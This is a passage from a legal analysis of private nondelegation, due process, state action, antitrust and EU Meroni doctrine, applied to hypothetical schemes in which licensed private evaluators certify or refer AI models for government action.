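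The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld these powers on 17 December 2025. The Fifth Circuit held them unconstitutional on their face on 11 June 2026, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Judge Duncan, 2026). Both courts had read *Consumers' Research* and asked whether the Authority was subordinate to the FTC, but they disagreed about three things.

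#### Whether later review is enough

The Sixth Circuit reasoned that a penalty the FTC can reverse is not final until the FTC has had a chance to review it. Duncan replied that by then the Authority has already investigated the owner, taken his records, searched his property, charged him and fined him, and that each of those steps is enforcement. If the owner settles for a smaller fine, the FTC may never see the case. He compared the scheme to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket drivers while the mayor reviews the fines, where most people would say that the enthusiasts enforce the speed limit.

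By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. In one case that Duncan described, investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had become illegal two weeks earlier. The vet had forgotten about them and had not tried to use the substance on a horse. The penalty was $5,000 and a 14-month ban from practice. An administrative law judge affirmed the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

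#### Whether the agency can cure the problem with its own rules

The Sixth Circuit pointed out that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to make the Authority ask permission before it investigates or sues. Duncan thought such a rule would rewrite the statute, because Congress had plainly given those decisions to the Authority and an agency cannot reassign them. On 19 December 2025, two days after the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the FTC approved a rule that requires the Authority to get FTC consent before issuing a subpoena or bringing a civil enforcement suit, according to the federal government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026). The Authority has told the courts that it has never used either power.

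#### What a facial challenge requires

A single lawful application defeats a facial challenge. The Sixth Circuit gave the example of a jockey filmed whipping a horse too often. Nobody needs to search or subpoena anything, and the FTC can watch the same film and decide for itself. Sauer and colleagues argue that in such a case the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. Duncan answered that the challengers objected to Congress giving the power to a private body at all, a defect present in every application, rather than to how the Authority used it in particular cases.

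The Sixth Circuit has the stronger argument on facial challenges, since the Supreme Court has repeatedly told lower courts to consider the applications most likely to be lawful. But its example fully supports its view only if someone suspends the jockey's penalty until the FTC has watched the film, because otherwise the jockey serves a punishment that no official has approved. The Fifth Circuit is closer on that point to *Consumers' Research*, where the Supreme Court stressed that the private company's projections had no legal or practical effect until the FCC decided they should.

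Drafters of an AI statute can avoid the dispute by writing into the Act a requirement that the agency consent before the private body acts. That would satisfy both courts. If they leave this to later regulations, they are relying on the Sixth Circuit's view, and a developer based in Texas could sue in the Fifth. The developer would not have to wait for a penalty, because Duncan held that people already subject to the Authority's rules could challenge its structure without first breaking one.

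#### The comparison with FINRA

The Authority's defenders relied on FINRA, which has disciplined stockbrokers for decades under the SEC. Duncan found the SEC's position much stronger than the FTC's. The SEC can investigate and sue on its own, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw FINRA's recognition. HISA gives the FTC none of these powers, and it names one company, which the FTC cannot replace. Duncan expressly left open whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional, but his list is still a useful guide to the controls that make a private enforcer look subordinate. An agency that licenses several IVOs and can revoke any licence already has one control that the FTC lacks.

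### The petitions at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether HISA is constitutional. In October 2024 it put the Fifth Circuit's ruling against the enforcement provisions on hold. On 30 June 2025 it set aside the decisions of the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits and told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Fifth and Sixth each reached the same result as before, so they still disagree. The Eighth, which had sided with the Authority in 2024, had not issued a new decision by July 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's summary.

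Four new petitions reached the Court in 2026. In May, Oklahoma and its allies asked it to reverse the Sixth Circuit. In August, the Authority and the federal government filed separate petitions asking it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas company, filed the fourth, which concerns the appointment of the Authority's directors. Sauer and colleagues urged the Court to take the two August petitions and hold Oklahoma's until it decided them, because the circuits disagree only about enforcement.

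The government's petition and Gulf Coast's were still pending on 12 September. Supreme Court Report, a site that forecasts the Court's docket, then gave the government's case a 62 percent chance of being heard, compared with about 4 percent for an ordinary paid petition. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its judgment, so HISA remains in force in most of the country. A lawyer advising on an AI scheme should check the docket in the government's case, No. 26-201, before relying on either circuit's view of enforcement.

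### Volokh's objection that the doctrine does not exist

Emory law professor Alexander Volokh argues in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023) that the Constitution contains no separate rule for private delegates, and that the intelligible principle requirement applies to them just as it does to public ones. In his view, other parts of the Constitution address the special dangers of private power. The Due Process Clause stops people from regulating their competitors, and the Appointments Clause governs who may exercise significant federal authority.

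The old cases lend him support. The decisive problem in *Schechter* was the President's unlimited discretion. In *Carter Coal*, the Court relied heavily on the smaller producers' due process rights, so its harsh criticism of private delegation was not the only ground for the result. *Currin*, *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research* all upheld the law in question. The Supreme Court has therefore never struck down a statute solely because a private body was insufficiently subordinate. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority in *Consumers' Research* but wrote separately that she doubted private nondelegation was an independent doctrine.

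The best answer to Volokh is the majority opinion in the same case, which treated private nondelegation as a separate doctrine. The Court first found that Congress had given the FCC an intelligible principle. It then reviewed the evidence on whether the private company was subordinate to the FCC, which would have been unnecessary if Volokh were right. The Sixth Circuit adds a structural argument: the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President, and if the branches may not trade those powers with one another, they should not be able to give them unchecked to an unelected company that cannot be impeached.

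That answer is enough for a lower court, which has to follow the Supreme Court's method. It is less reliable as a prediction of what the Supreme Court will do, because the Justices could still decide that due process and the Appointments Clause make a separate private nondelegation doctrine unnecessary.

#### The Appointments Clause alternative

The Appointments Clause requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint "Officers of the United States", with Senate approval for the most senior. Someone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law is normally an officer. The Authority chooses its own directors, but Gulf Coast Racing argues that their power makes them officers, whatever the Authority's legal form. Volokh made the same argument in a Reason Foundation brief supporting the challenge, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and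 Protective Association v. Black*, as did Berry (2026) in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument. Duncan held that *Lebron* supplies the test for whether a company is part of the government, and that the Authority fails it because private individuals incorporated it in Delaware and the government appoints none of its directors. Gulf Coast objected that Congress could then avoid the Clause by giving public power to any company that someone had incorporated in time, as had happened here shortly before HISA passed. Duncan replied that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this because it forbids giving private parties unsupervised power. His answer therefore depends on the doctrine that Volokh rejects. If the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine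 and kept *Lebron* as it is, a private regulator could escape both limits.

The two theories require different repairs to an AI scheme. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an IVO with too much power needs a federal agency that can overrule it in time. Under the Appointments Clause theory, the people who run the IVO may need a federal appointment, which would defeat much of the purpose of using a private evaluator. An IVO that only advises is safe under both theories, since nonbinding advice is hardly "significant authority".

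### Running the FRONTIER Act through the test

The table applies the four questions to the bill's referral mechanism and three variations. In all four cases, the evaluator is an ordinary licensed IVO, which is private under *Lebron*. No court has ruled on any AI scheme of this kind, so "settled" means a Supreme Court decision covers the point in principle.

| Arrangement | Can an agency reject or change the result? | Does it take effect first? | Likely result | Settled or inferred |
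|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: IVO refers an imminent risk and the Secretary decides | Yes | No | Valid | Settled for the referral; inferred for the IVO's access to the developer |
| IVO certificate required for release, with no agency review | No | Yes | Probably invalid | Inferred, mainly from *Carter Coal* and the 2022 HISA ruling |
| IVO suspends a model, and the suspension stands during an appeal | Yes, but only afterwards | Yes | Invalid in the Fifth Circuit; probably survives a facial challenge in the Sixth | Inferred from conflicting decisions |
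| Agency routinely approves IVO findings | Yes | No | Valid | Settled for recommendations; inferred where the finding sets policy |

#### The referral

Suppose Tarn, now a licensed IVO, reports that Petrel poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Ordering Marlow to withdraw the model is plainly a governmental power, and only the Secretary holds it. The Secretary may ignore the referral, and Petrel stays on sale until the Secretary signs an order. Tarn's role is therefore like that of the coal boards in *Sunshine Anthracite*. The scheme would satisfy *Consumers' Research* even if the Secretary always followed Tarn's advice. It should also satisfy the public nondelegation doctrine, because the bill defines the risk by deaths and damage, which is more specific than statutes the Court has upheld that told an official only to set "fair and equitable" prices.

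A challenger would have a stronger case against the IVO's continuing assessment. Marlow must open its systems to Tarn or pay a penalty, and Duncan counted investigation itself as executive power. Marlow could argue that Tarn decides what to inspect, no official approves each inspection, and review afterward comes too late.

The bill's defenders have good replies. Tarn cannot issue a subpoena, impose a fine or sue, and if Marlow refuses access, only the government can seek a penalty. The Under Secretary must approve Tarn's methods before licensing it and can revoke the licence later. Federal securities law has also long required public companies to hire private accountants and show them their financial records. The challenge would probably fail, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning puts this part of the bill most at risk. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a developer bring access disputes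 to the Under Secretary before any penalty starts to run.

#### A certificate as a condition of release

The statute in the original Petrel story works this way. Osier would be the natural challenger because its model failed Tarn's evaluation. It would argue that a private company decides who may sell a product nationwide, and that no official can correct the company's mistakes.

Marlow's lawyers would defend the scheme by citing *Currin* and arguing that Congress wrote the ban and the certificate merely records that a model falls outside it. They could add that since 2008 federal law has required independent laboratories to test children's products before sale. But a laboratory that tests a toy for lead compares a measurement with a limit set by law. Tarn had to decide what counted as a refusal, and Petrel's pass depended on that choice. The more an evaluator's verdict depends on such choices,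 the more it resembles a licensing decision rather than a laboratory result.

The simplest fix is for the agency itself to grant or refuse permission, using Tarn's certificate as evidence. It might also be enough to give Osier the right to a fresh review by the agency within a short deadline. Osier's model would stay off the market during the review, but the cause would be Congress's own ban, not Tarn's decision. That distinction is reasonable, though no court has tested it on AI.

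#### A suspension that stands during an appeal

Now suppose Petrel is on sale and earns Marlow $2 million a day. Tarn finds a serious flaw and uses its power to suspend the model at once. Marlow appeals to the agency, which takes 60 days to reverse the suspension. By then, Marlow has lost $120 million under an order that no official approved.

The Fifth Circuit would very probably strike this power down because it closely resembles the Authority's immediate penalties. A facial challenge in the Sixth Circuit would probably fail if the agency could lift the suspension at any time and decide the appeal afresh. Marlow could still argue that the power was unlawful as applied to it, because the Sixth Circuit left such claims for later.

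Requiring developers to consent in advance would not reliably protect the delegated power from a nondelegation challenge. Racehorse owners and trainers must sign an agreement to obey the Authority before they can take part in covered races. FBT Gibbons reports that courts have not yet decided whether people who sign under those conditions have knowingly and voluntarily given up their rights.

An on-call official could sign one of the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders within hours, almost as fast as an IVO could act. This weakens supporters' argument that IVOs need the power to suspend because a dangerous model cannot wait for a civil servant. If Congress wants a faster response, it could let an IVO's suspension lapse after 24 hours unless an official confirms it. That would shorten the unsupervised period, but under Duncan's reasoning even one day would be open to challenge.

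#### Routine approval

In the last variation, an official receives 40 findings from IVOs every month and signs all of them. Under *Consumers' Research*, the scheme is valid no matter how little time the official spends on each finding, as long as the official has the legal power to refuse and a finding has no effect on a developer until it is signed.

The official must be able to reject Tarn's findings on their substance. If the official may check only that Tarn followed its approved method, the scheme has the defect that the Fifth Circuit found in HISA in 2022. Treating silence as approval is less clearly unlawful, because the FCC's rules treated the contribution figure as approved if the agency did nothing for 14 days, and the Supreme Court upheld that system. But those figures came from arithmetic, and a court might require an actual decision before a finding about catastrophic risk could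 bind a developer.

Marlow could also challenge the finding under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. An official who signed the finding without reading it would struggle to explain to a judge why it was right.

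## Checking a state scheme, and the limits set by due process and state action

A state that copied the FRONTIER Act would not have to satisfy *Consumers' Research*. The private nondelegation doctrine rests on the US Constitution's division of power among Congress, the President and the federal courts, which does not bind the states. State courts apply their own constitutions and often limit delegation more strictly than federal courts do. The US Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for excessive delegation in only three cases, all from 1935 and 1936. State courts strike down about ten statutes a year on that ground, according to a count cited in *Nondelegation in the States* (Silver, 2022).

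Results vary between states. Kentucky's highest court invalidated a city's contract with its police union because the contract required arbitration, while California's has allowed arbitrators to settle firefighters' terms of employment. Silver finds that the tests courts recite poorly predict their decisions, so a lawyer needs the state's closest precedents as well as its official test. Texas and California both have detailed case law on private delegates, but they take different approaches.

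### The eight questions in Texas

In 1993 the Texas legislature authorised a private foundation, run by cotton growers, to eradicate the boll weevil, an insect that was destroying about $20 million of cotton a year. The foundation could charge every grower in a zone that voted to join, and its staff could enter their land. A grower who was more than ten days late paying had to destroy the crop. In the Lower Rio Grande Valley, growers voted to end the programme after 21 months, but the foundation kept billing them for the $9 million debt it had run up.

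The growers sued, and the Texas Supreme Court struck the statute down in *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen* (1997). The court reasoned that private delegates need closer scrutiny than agencies because they may have money at stake and because no voter or official chose them. The table applies the court's eight questions to the foundation and to Tarn, the evaluator in the invented Petrel case, assuming that a state requires Tarn's certificate before release.

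| Question | Growers' foundation | Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Can a public body meaningfully review its decisions? | No: officials could not review the charges or the debt | No: the agency only files the certificate |
| Do the people affected have a say? | Yes: growers voted on joining and on the charges | No: Osier and the public have none |
| Does it apply the law to individuals as well as write rules? | Yes, which counted against it | Yes: it passes or fails each model |
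| Does it have a financial interest? | Yes: board members grew cotton | Yes: Marlow pays it |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | Not counted, because the court could have removed that power alone | No |
| Is its power narrow in time, extent and subject? | Unclear: one type of pest, but no limit on cost or duration | Partly: one danger, but no expiry date |
| Does it have special expertise? | Not necessarily, but growers' votes made up for this | Yes |
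| Did the legislature give it enough guidance? | No: nothing on how to set charges or limit debt | Partly: a clear aim, but nothing on scoring |

A delegation does not have to pass on all eight questions. The foundation's failed because most of the answers went against it, and Tarn's would be at serious risk of failing with four answers clearly against it. The state could improve three of those four without changing its testing methods by giving Osier an appeal to the agency, consulting developers and the public on the test, and barring evaluators with a stake in the result.

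The court acknowledged that representation and expertise conflict, since the people a decision affects are rarely the specialists. It contrasted the growers with the private association that writes the National Electrical Code, whose members include contractors, manufacturers, inspectors, insurers, unions and consumer groups. An AI standards committee with two Marlow engineers and no consumers would be less representative than that association.

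Texas courts ask the eight questions only if the legislature has delegated power, as the Texas Attorney General explains in an opinion on a later case, *FM Properties*. A voluntary audit like those California's SB 813 recognises would probably not count as a delegation, so courts would not reach the eight questions.

Failing this test need not end a programme. After the ruling, the Texas legislature quickly amended the boll weevil statute and the eradication work continued. *Delegations to Private Entities*, a review of later Texas cases, concludes that fears about the ruling were probably overstated.

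### California's demand for safeguards

Under the shorter test used by California's courts, the legislature must settle the fundamental policy issues itself and provide adequate direction and safeguards against abuse. Tobriner (1968), in *Kugler v. Yocum*, applied this test to a proposed law that would have required the small city of Alhambra to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the City and the County of Los Angeles paid theirs. Alhambra's council objected that outsiders would be setting its wages. Tobriner replied that matching Los Angeles was the fundamental policy, and Alhambra's voters would be choosing it. The safeguard was that the City and County had to pay their own rates, so they had no reason to make them extravagant.

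An evaluator that developers pay has no such built-in restraint, because a lenient certificate does it little harm unless an accident exposes the mistake. The state would have to write the safeguards into the law. Three later cases are a guide to what those safeguards might look like.

Elkington (1971), in *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors*, struck down a law under which timber owners wrote the rules for logging. Four of the five members of each drafting committee owned timber, and two-thirds of the private timber ownership voting in the district had to approve any rule. A state board then had to accept every rule that fitted the purposes of the Act, and could not write its own. The Act gave the committees no standards on erosion or flooding, and Elkington held that the owners' financial interest made this lack of standards worse. The legislature had since added two public members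 with environmental knowledge to each committee, but that did not save the law, because the owners kept their veto. Adding independent experts to an AI standards committee would also be inadequate if developers still had to approve the standards.

In *Gerawan Farming* (2017), by contrast, the California Supreme Court upheld a law that lets a mediator fix the terms of a contract between a farm and its workers' union. The parties choose the mediator jointly or from a state list, and bias disqualifies a candidate. A state board can send back terms that are arbitrary or rest on clear factual errors, and a court can review the board's decision. The board returned six terms in Gerawan's case. The statute gave the mediator only an open-ended list of factors, with no formula for weighing them, but the court accepted this as sufficient guidance.

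The closest precedent for AI may be Monsanto's challenge to the listing of glyphosate, a weedkiller, as a carcinogen. California law requires the state to list certain chemicals that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has identified, and businesses must then warn people about exposure. The California Court of Appeal (2018) upheld this even though, on Monsanto's account, the state's own scientists had found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. A company can escape liability by proving that the exposure poses no significant risk, so it can rebut the agency's finding before facing a penalty. The court also relied on the scientific reputation the agency had built well before the law was passed.

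A state could give an AI evaluator's finding similar force by letting it trigger a duty to warn users, while giving the developer a chance to disprove it. The Monsanto decision supports a mandatory certificate less strongly than a warning, because keeping a model off the market is a harsher consequence and because the agency in that case belonged to 25 governments, not to private owners.

California courts define "fundamental" issues broadly, which helps the state. If the legislature had evaluators decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, it would be leaving them a large question, but a court might say that the legislature had already made the basic choice to prevent catastrophe. The dispute would then be over safeguards, and Tarn's certificate would probably fail because no agency reviews it and no rule bars conflicts of interest.

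### Why some states reject future editions

A legislature can copy an existing private standard into law without delegating anything, because its members can read what they are voting for. If the statute instead adopts "the most recent edition", a private committee can later change the law without another vote by the legislature.

Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law relied on the American Medical Association's guides to rating physical impairment. After a worker had received 104 weeks of total disability benefits, the insurer could have a doctor rate the worker under the latest edition, and the worker was presumed totally disabled if the rating was at least 50 percent, according to Midpage's *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)* (2017). A lower rating could move the worker to partial disability benefits, which run out after 500 weeks. The association could therefore change workers'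 benefits by revising its rating method.

A lower court objected that the legislature had approved editions after the fourth in advance (WorkCompWriter, *PA Court Strikes Down Use of AMA Guides, 6th Ed*, 2015). In 2017, the state's Supreme Court agreed that the legislature may not give another body "de facto control over matters of policy" and struck down the whole section (Justia, *Protz v. Workers Compensation Appeals Board*). The legislature responded in 2018 by naming a particular printing of the sixth edition and lowering the threshold to 35 percent.

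Other states are more permissive. In 1996, New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a reference to the latest edition of the same guides, and some states accept future versions of the National Electrical Code. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a statute to rely on future editions of private drug lists because their publishers wrote them for the profession, independently of the statute. That reasoning would support relying on a general AI standard used worldwide more than on a benchmark written to satisfy one state's licensing law.

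In Monsanto's case, California's appeal court did not accept that independence alone settled the matter. It distinguished between adding an item under an existing rule, as when scientists identify another carcinogen, and creating a new rule, as when a private body revises a model building code. Under that distinction, Tarn's finding that Petrel gives dangerous answers would add an item under an existing rule. A committee's decision to lower the required refusal rate from 95 to 90 percent would create a new rule, which a public authority should adopt.

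The safest statute names a dated edition, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and lets an agency adopt later ones after a short public comment period. This makes updates somewhat slower than supporters of private standards expect. If the legislature fears that an old test will become useless before the agency acts, it can give the agency emergency power to adopt the new one temporarily.

### Bias and the decision-maker's money

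The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds the states as well as the federal government, and it requires an unbiased decision-maker. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for alcohol offences and received part of the court costs, $12 in Tumey's case, only if he convicted them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because such an arrangement would tempt an average person in the mayor's position to convict. A challenger therefore does not have to prove that money changed the result.

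A financial interest can violate due process even if the decision-maker doesn't personally receive the money. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), fines from the mayor's court supplied about half of the village's revenue in one year, though the mayor kept none of them. The Court again found a violation, and held that a fresh trial before another judge would not cure it, because a defendant is entitled to a neutral judge from the start. An AI scheme that offers a fresh review of each penalty could therefore pass the Sixth Circuit's delegation test but still violate due process if a biased evaluator imposed the penalty.

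#### Competitors as judges and rule-writers

*Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973) concerned Alabama's optometry board, whose members all practised independently. The board brought charges against optometrists who worked for a chain of shops, aiming to revoke the licences of all optometrists in corporate employment, nearly half of those in the state. Because board members stood to gain those optometrists' customers, the Supreme Court agreed that they could not decide the case.

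Competitors have somewhat more freedom to write general rules. In 1979 the Court upheld a Texas law that reserved four of the six seats on the state optometry board for members of one professional association, but noted that any optometrist facing discipline would still be entitled to an impartial hearing.

The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia set a limit on such rule-writing in *Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation* (2016). Congress had told Amtrak to write performance standards jointly with a federal agency. The standards affected freight railroads, which compete with Amtrak for track space. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed, an arbitrator could impose Amtrak's version. Citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Carter Coal*, the court held that giving a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors violated due process. This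 was true even though Amtrak counted as part of the government. Two years later, the court removed the arbitrator and upheld the rest of the scheme, because Amtrak could no longer set standards without the agency's agreement.

#### Arrangements that pass

*Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) shows that working for a private company does not in itself make a decision-maker biased. Private insurers ran part of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, and appointed the officers who heard disputes over claims. The government paid both the claims and the officers' salaries, so the insurers gained nothing by refusing a claim. The Court presumed the officers impartial and required the claimants to show otherwise.

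The Court is also less strict with people who investigate or accuse than with those who judge. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), it allowed a labour official to seek penalties that partly reimbursed the official's agency, because a separate judge decided whether the employer owed them. An evaluator that refers a dangerous model to an agency is closer to that official than to the mayor in *Tumey*.

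Tarn falls between these cases. If Marlow pays the same fee for a pass or a fail, Tarn has no direct stake in the result, but it may still hope for repeat business. Osier would have to explain why that hope makes Tarn more likely to fail *Osier's* model. Osier's argument is much easier to make if Marlow finances Tarn generally, since keeping a rival off the market would please Tarn's main backer. Illinois's rule against financial interests between an auditor and the developer it audits would not, on its face, cover an auditor that depends on the developer's competitor.

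Due process gives little protection against lenient evaluation, so that protection has to come from the statute. Osier has lost sales and can complain, but a member of the public who fears that Petrel is dangerous has not lost liberty or property when Tarn approves it. Elkington held that the logging law denied due process to the affected public, but that was a state appeal court ruling in 1971, and a federal court would be unlikely to hear such a general complaint today.

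### When a private opinion becomes the state's decision

Private companies owe nobody constitutional due process. Brown (2016), in *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers*, objects that this frees private parties from the Constitution even when an official doing the same work would be bound by it. Osier can always challenge the statute that gives Tarn's certificate its force, because a legislature passed it. To challenge Tarn's own conduct, such as refusing a hearing, Osier must show state action, meaning that the conduct is legally attributable to the government.

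In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), doctors and review committees at private nursing homes in New York decided that some patients no longer needed so much care and should move to cheaper facilities. The state, which was paying for their care, reduced their benefits to match. The patients claimed a constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the transfers. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the decisions rested on medical judgment, under "professional standards that are not established by the State". Regulating and funding the homes did not make the state responsible for the decisions. It would have had to compel them, or encourage them so strongly that they became its own.

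*American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999) came from the same Pennsylvania compensation system as the impairment guides. Insurers could withhold payment for medical treatment while a private review organisation reviewed whether it was necessary. The Court held that withholding payment was the insurers' own choice, even though the law permitted it. But it added that the review organisation's decision, like a judge's, "may properly be considered state action".

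An evaluator that only gives an expert opinion, using methods from its own field, is therefore probably a private actor with no constitutional duty to hear the developer, even if it holds a state licence and the agency usually agrees with it. The agency does have that duty when it acts on the opinion, so the state still needs a fair procedure.

Tarn's certificate is harder to classify. Marlow's lawyers would cite *Blum* and argue that Tarn exercises professional judgment and the law merely attaches a result to it. Osier would answer that the nursing-home doctors in *Blum* were treating their own patients, while Tarn's role, like that of the Pennsylvania reviewers, is to settle a question for the state. Osier has the better comparison, though the Court's remark about reviewers was not necessary to its decision. Professional skill alone would not keep Tarn from being treated as a state actor.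 In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court held that a private doctor treating prisoners under a state contract was a state actor.

Writing detailed scoring rules also makes the result look more like the state's own action. But detailed rules help a scheme pass the Texas and California delegation tests, and a vague mandate could lead a court to strike down the whole statute. Drafters should generally write detailed rules and provide fair hearings.

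### Antitrust and active supervision

In antitrust law, "state action" has a different meaning. It refers to an immunity from federal antitrust claims for people who carry out a state's policy of replacing competition with regulation. Private parties get this immunity only if the state has clearly chosen to displace competition and actively supervises what they do.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court extended the supervision requirement to state bodies controlled by active members of the market they regulate. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper teeth-whitening services, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the providers and others to stop. The board was a state agency under North Carolina law, but it had no immunity because no state official outside the board had reviewed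 the policy.

To count as active supervision, a state official who does not compete in the market must:

- review the substance of the decision as well as the procedure
- have power to veto or change it
- actually exercise supervision, since an unused power is not enough.

This requirement is stricter than the federal delegation test, under which the FCC's silence could count as approval. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), private bureaus set fees that took effect unless a state objected in time, and state officials had at most checked the arithmetic in some filings. The Court refused antitrust immunity. A state official who signs evaluators' findings without reading them would expose everyone involved to the same objection.

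Even if immunity does not apply, Osier would still have to prove a violation, such as an agreement between Tarn and Marlow that unreasonably restrained competition. If it won, it could recover three times its losses.

A private standard can also lead to liability without any state licence. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the National Electrical Code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million before tripling, and the Supreme Court refused to give the vote the immunity that protects political lobbying. The Texas court held up this same association as a model, but it was open to capture by members who could pay to bring in voters.

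### An evaluator financed by a rival

Suppose Marlow supplies 60 percent of Tarn's budget and appoints three of its five directors. Tarn then fails Osier's model under a state scheme. The table compares two versions of the law. Under the first, Tarn's certificate is decisive. Under the second, a neutral agency examines the evidence, hears from Osier and decides for itself before any restriction begins. No court has applied these tests to an AI evaluator, so each result is an inference from the cases above.

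| Test | Tarn's certificate decides | The agency decides afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Texas's eight questions | Probably invalid: no review, and a rival's money | Probably valid |
| California's safeguards | Probably invalid, as in *Bayside* | Probably valid if Osier can rebut Tarn's evidence |
| Future versions of Tarn's test | Invalid in states that follow *Protz* | Valid if the agency adopts each version |
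| Due process: bias | Probably a violation, as in *Gibson* | Probably no violation |
| State action: Tarn's own conduct | Probably the state's, as with Pennsylvania's reviewers | Probably private, as in *Blum* |
| Antitrust immunity | None without active supervision | Likely for the agency's order, if state law clearly authorises it; not for a private deal between Tarn and Marlow |

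## Checking a scheme under European Union and English law

US federal courts usually accept a delegation if the agency is free to reject the private evaluator's findings, even if it rarely does. The European Union's oldest precedent on delegation is stricter because it limits how much discretion a private body may hold. English law does not limit how much discretion Parliament may give a private body, and English courts mainly ask whether someone can challenge the body's decision afterwards.

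### Meroni and the scrap-metal levy

In the 1950s, steelmakers in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, relied on imported scrap iron that cost more than local scrap. The Community's executive, the High Authority, made steelmakers pay a levy on the scrap they bought and used the money to lower the price of imports. Two Brussels companies organised under Belgian private law ran the scheme. They calculated and collected the levy, and estimated what a steelmaker owed if it did not declare its purchases.

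An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, did not pay. The High Authority ordered it to pay the sum that the Brussels companies had calculated, without explaining how they had reached it. Meroni sued and won in the European Court of Justice's *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), one of a pair of judgments from the same day. The reasoning gives four tests for any power that an EU institution hands to an outside body:

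1. The institution must delegate by an express decision, because the Court will not presume a delegation.
2. The institution cannot give away more power than it holds.
3. The outside body must have the same duties as the institution, including the duty to give reasons, and face the same review by the courts.
4. The power must be executive and clearly defined, so that a court can check its use against objective criteria. The institution must keep any discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy.

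The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and publish certain data, and companies could challenge it in court. None of this applied to the Brussels companies, so they were less constrained than the body that appointed them. They also had no objective criteria for making their estimates.

The High Authority argued that it had formally adopted the companies' figures as its own and that its representative could make any of their decisions subject to its approval. Both arguments would have had a good chance under *Consumers' Research*, the US Supreme Court's 2025 decision, but the European judges rejected them. The High Authority had conceded that it adopted the figures without being able to add anything, and the judges took this as proof that it had given the power away. They also held that a right to refuse approval was not enough control.

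Patrin (2021) studied the case file in the Court's archives and found that the judges built the ruling step by step from the parties' arguments. They began with companies' loss of judicial protection, then turned to delegation and the balance between institutions. This history suggests that a scheme where the evaluator gives no reasons and companies cannot appeal is vulnerable to challenge under *Meroni*, even if the evaluator has little discretion.

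Suppose the European Commission let Tarn certify models such as Petrel. A rule that a model must refuse 95 percent of a fixed list of dangerous questions is the kind of objective criterion that *Meroni* requires. It is harder to defend letting Tarn decide whether a response counts as a refusal if it declines to answer but names the textbook chapter that contains the answer. The test in the US FRONTIER Act, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, would almost certainly be too open-ended for a private body to apply with binding effect.

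### What the short-selling case changed

EU institutions have since created dozens of agencies, and a strict reading of *Meroni* would have left many of them with little to do. The Court relaxed the rule in 2014 (Case C-270/12). The United Kingdom had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict short selling, which is a way of betting that a price will fall. Stanley explains in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* that ESMA could act if there was a threat to the markets or the financial system that national authorities had not dealt with or could not deal with.

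Deciding what counts as a threat takes judgment, but the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the UK's argument that this gave ESMA too much discretion. ESMA had to consider listed factors, consult the EU's board for systemic risk, and review each measure at least every three months, after which the measure lapsed unless ESMA renewed it. The Court held in *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) that such conditions and criteria limited the agency's discretion enough to make the power lawful. Repasi (2014), in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, quotes the Court's conclusion that ESMA's powers "comply with the requirements laid down in Meroni".

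The Court therefore kept *Meroni* but read it less strictly. It also pointed out that the Brussels companies were private, while ESMA was a public body created by EU legislation. The better reading is that the Court relaxed the rule only for bodies inside the EU's own system of accountability and judicial review. A private evaluator could argue that discretion bounded by conditions is now acceptable for anyone, but then the Court would have had no need to mention the difference. Anyone drafting a scheme for a private body should assume that the 1958 version of *Meroni* still applies.

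A 2024 judgment offers a way around the problem. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that winds up failing banks, decided to have Banco Popular sold to Santander for one euro, and the Commission endorsed the plan the same morning. In *Commission v Single Resolution Board*, the Court held that the plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. By doing so, the Commission took responsibility for the plan's discretionary parts, and people who had lost money had to sue the Commission. An AI scheme could likewise have the Commission approve each evaluator's finding, provided that the Commission can reach a different view on the substance and defend the result in court as its own.

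### Standards written by private bodies

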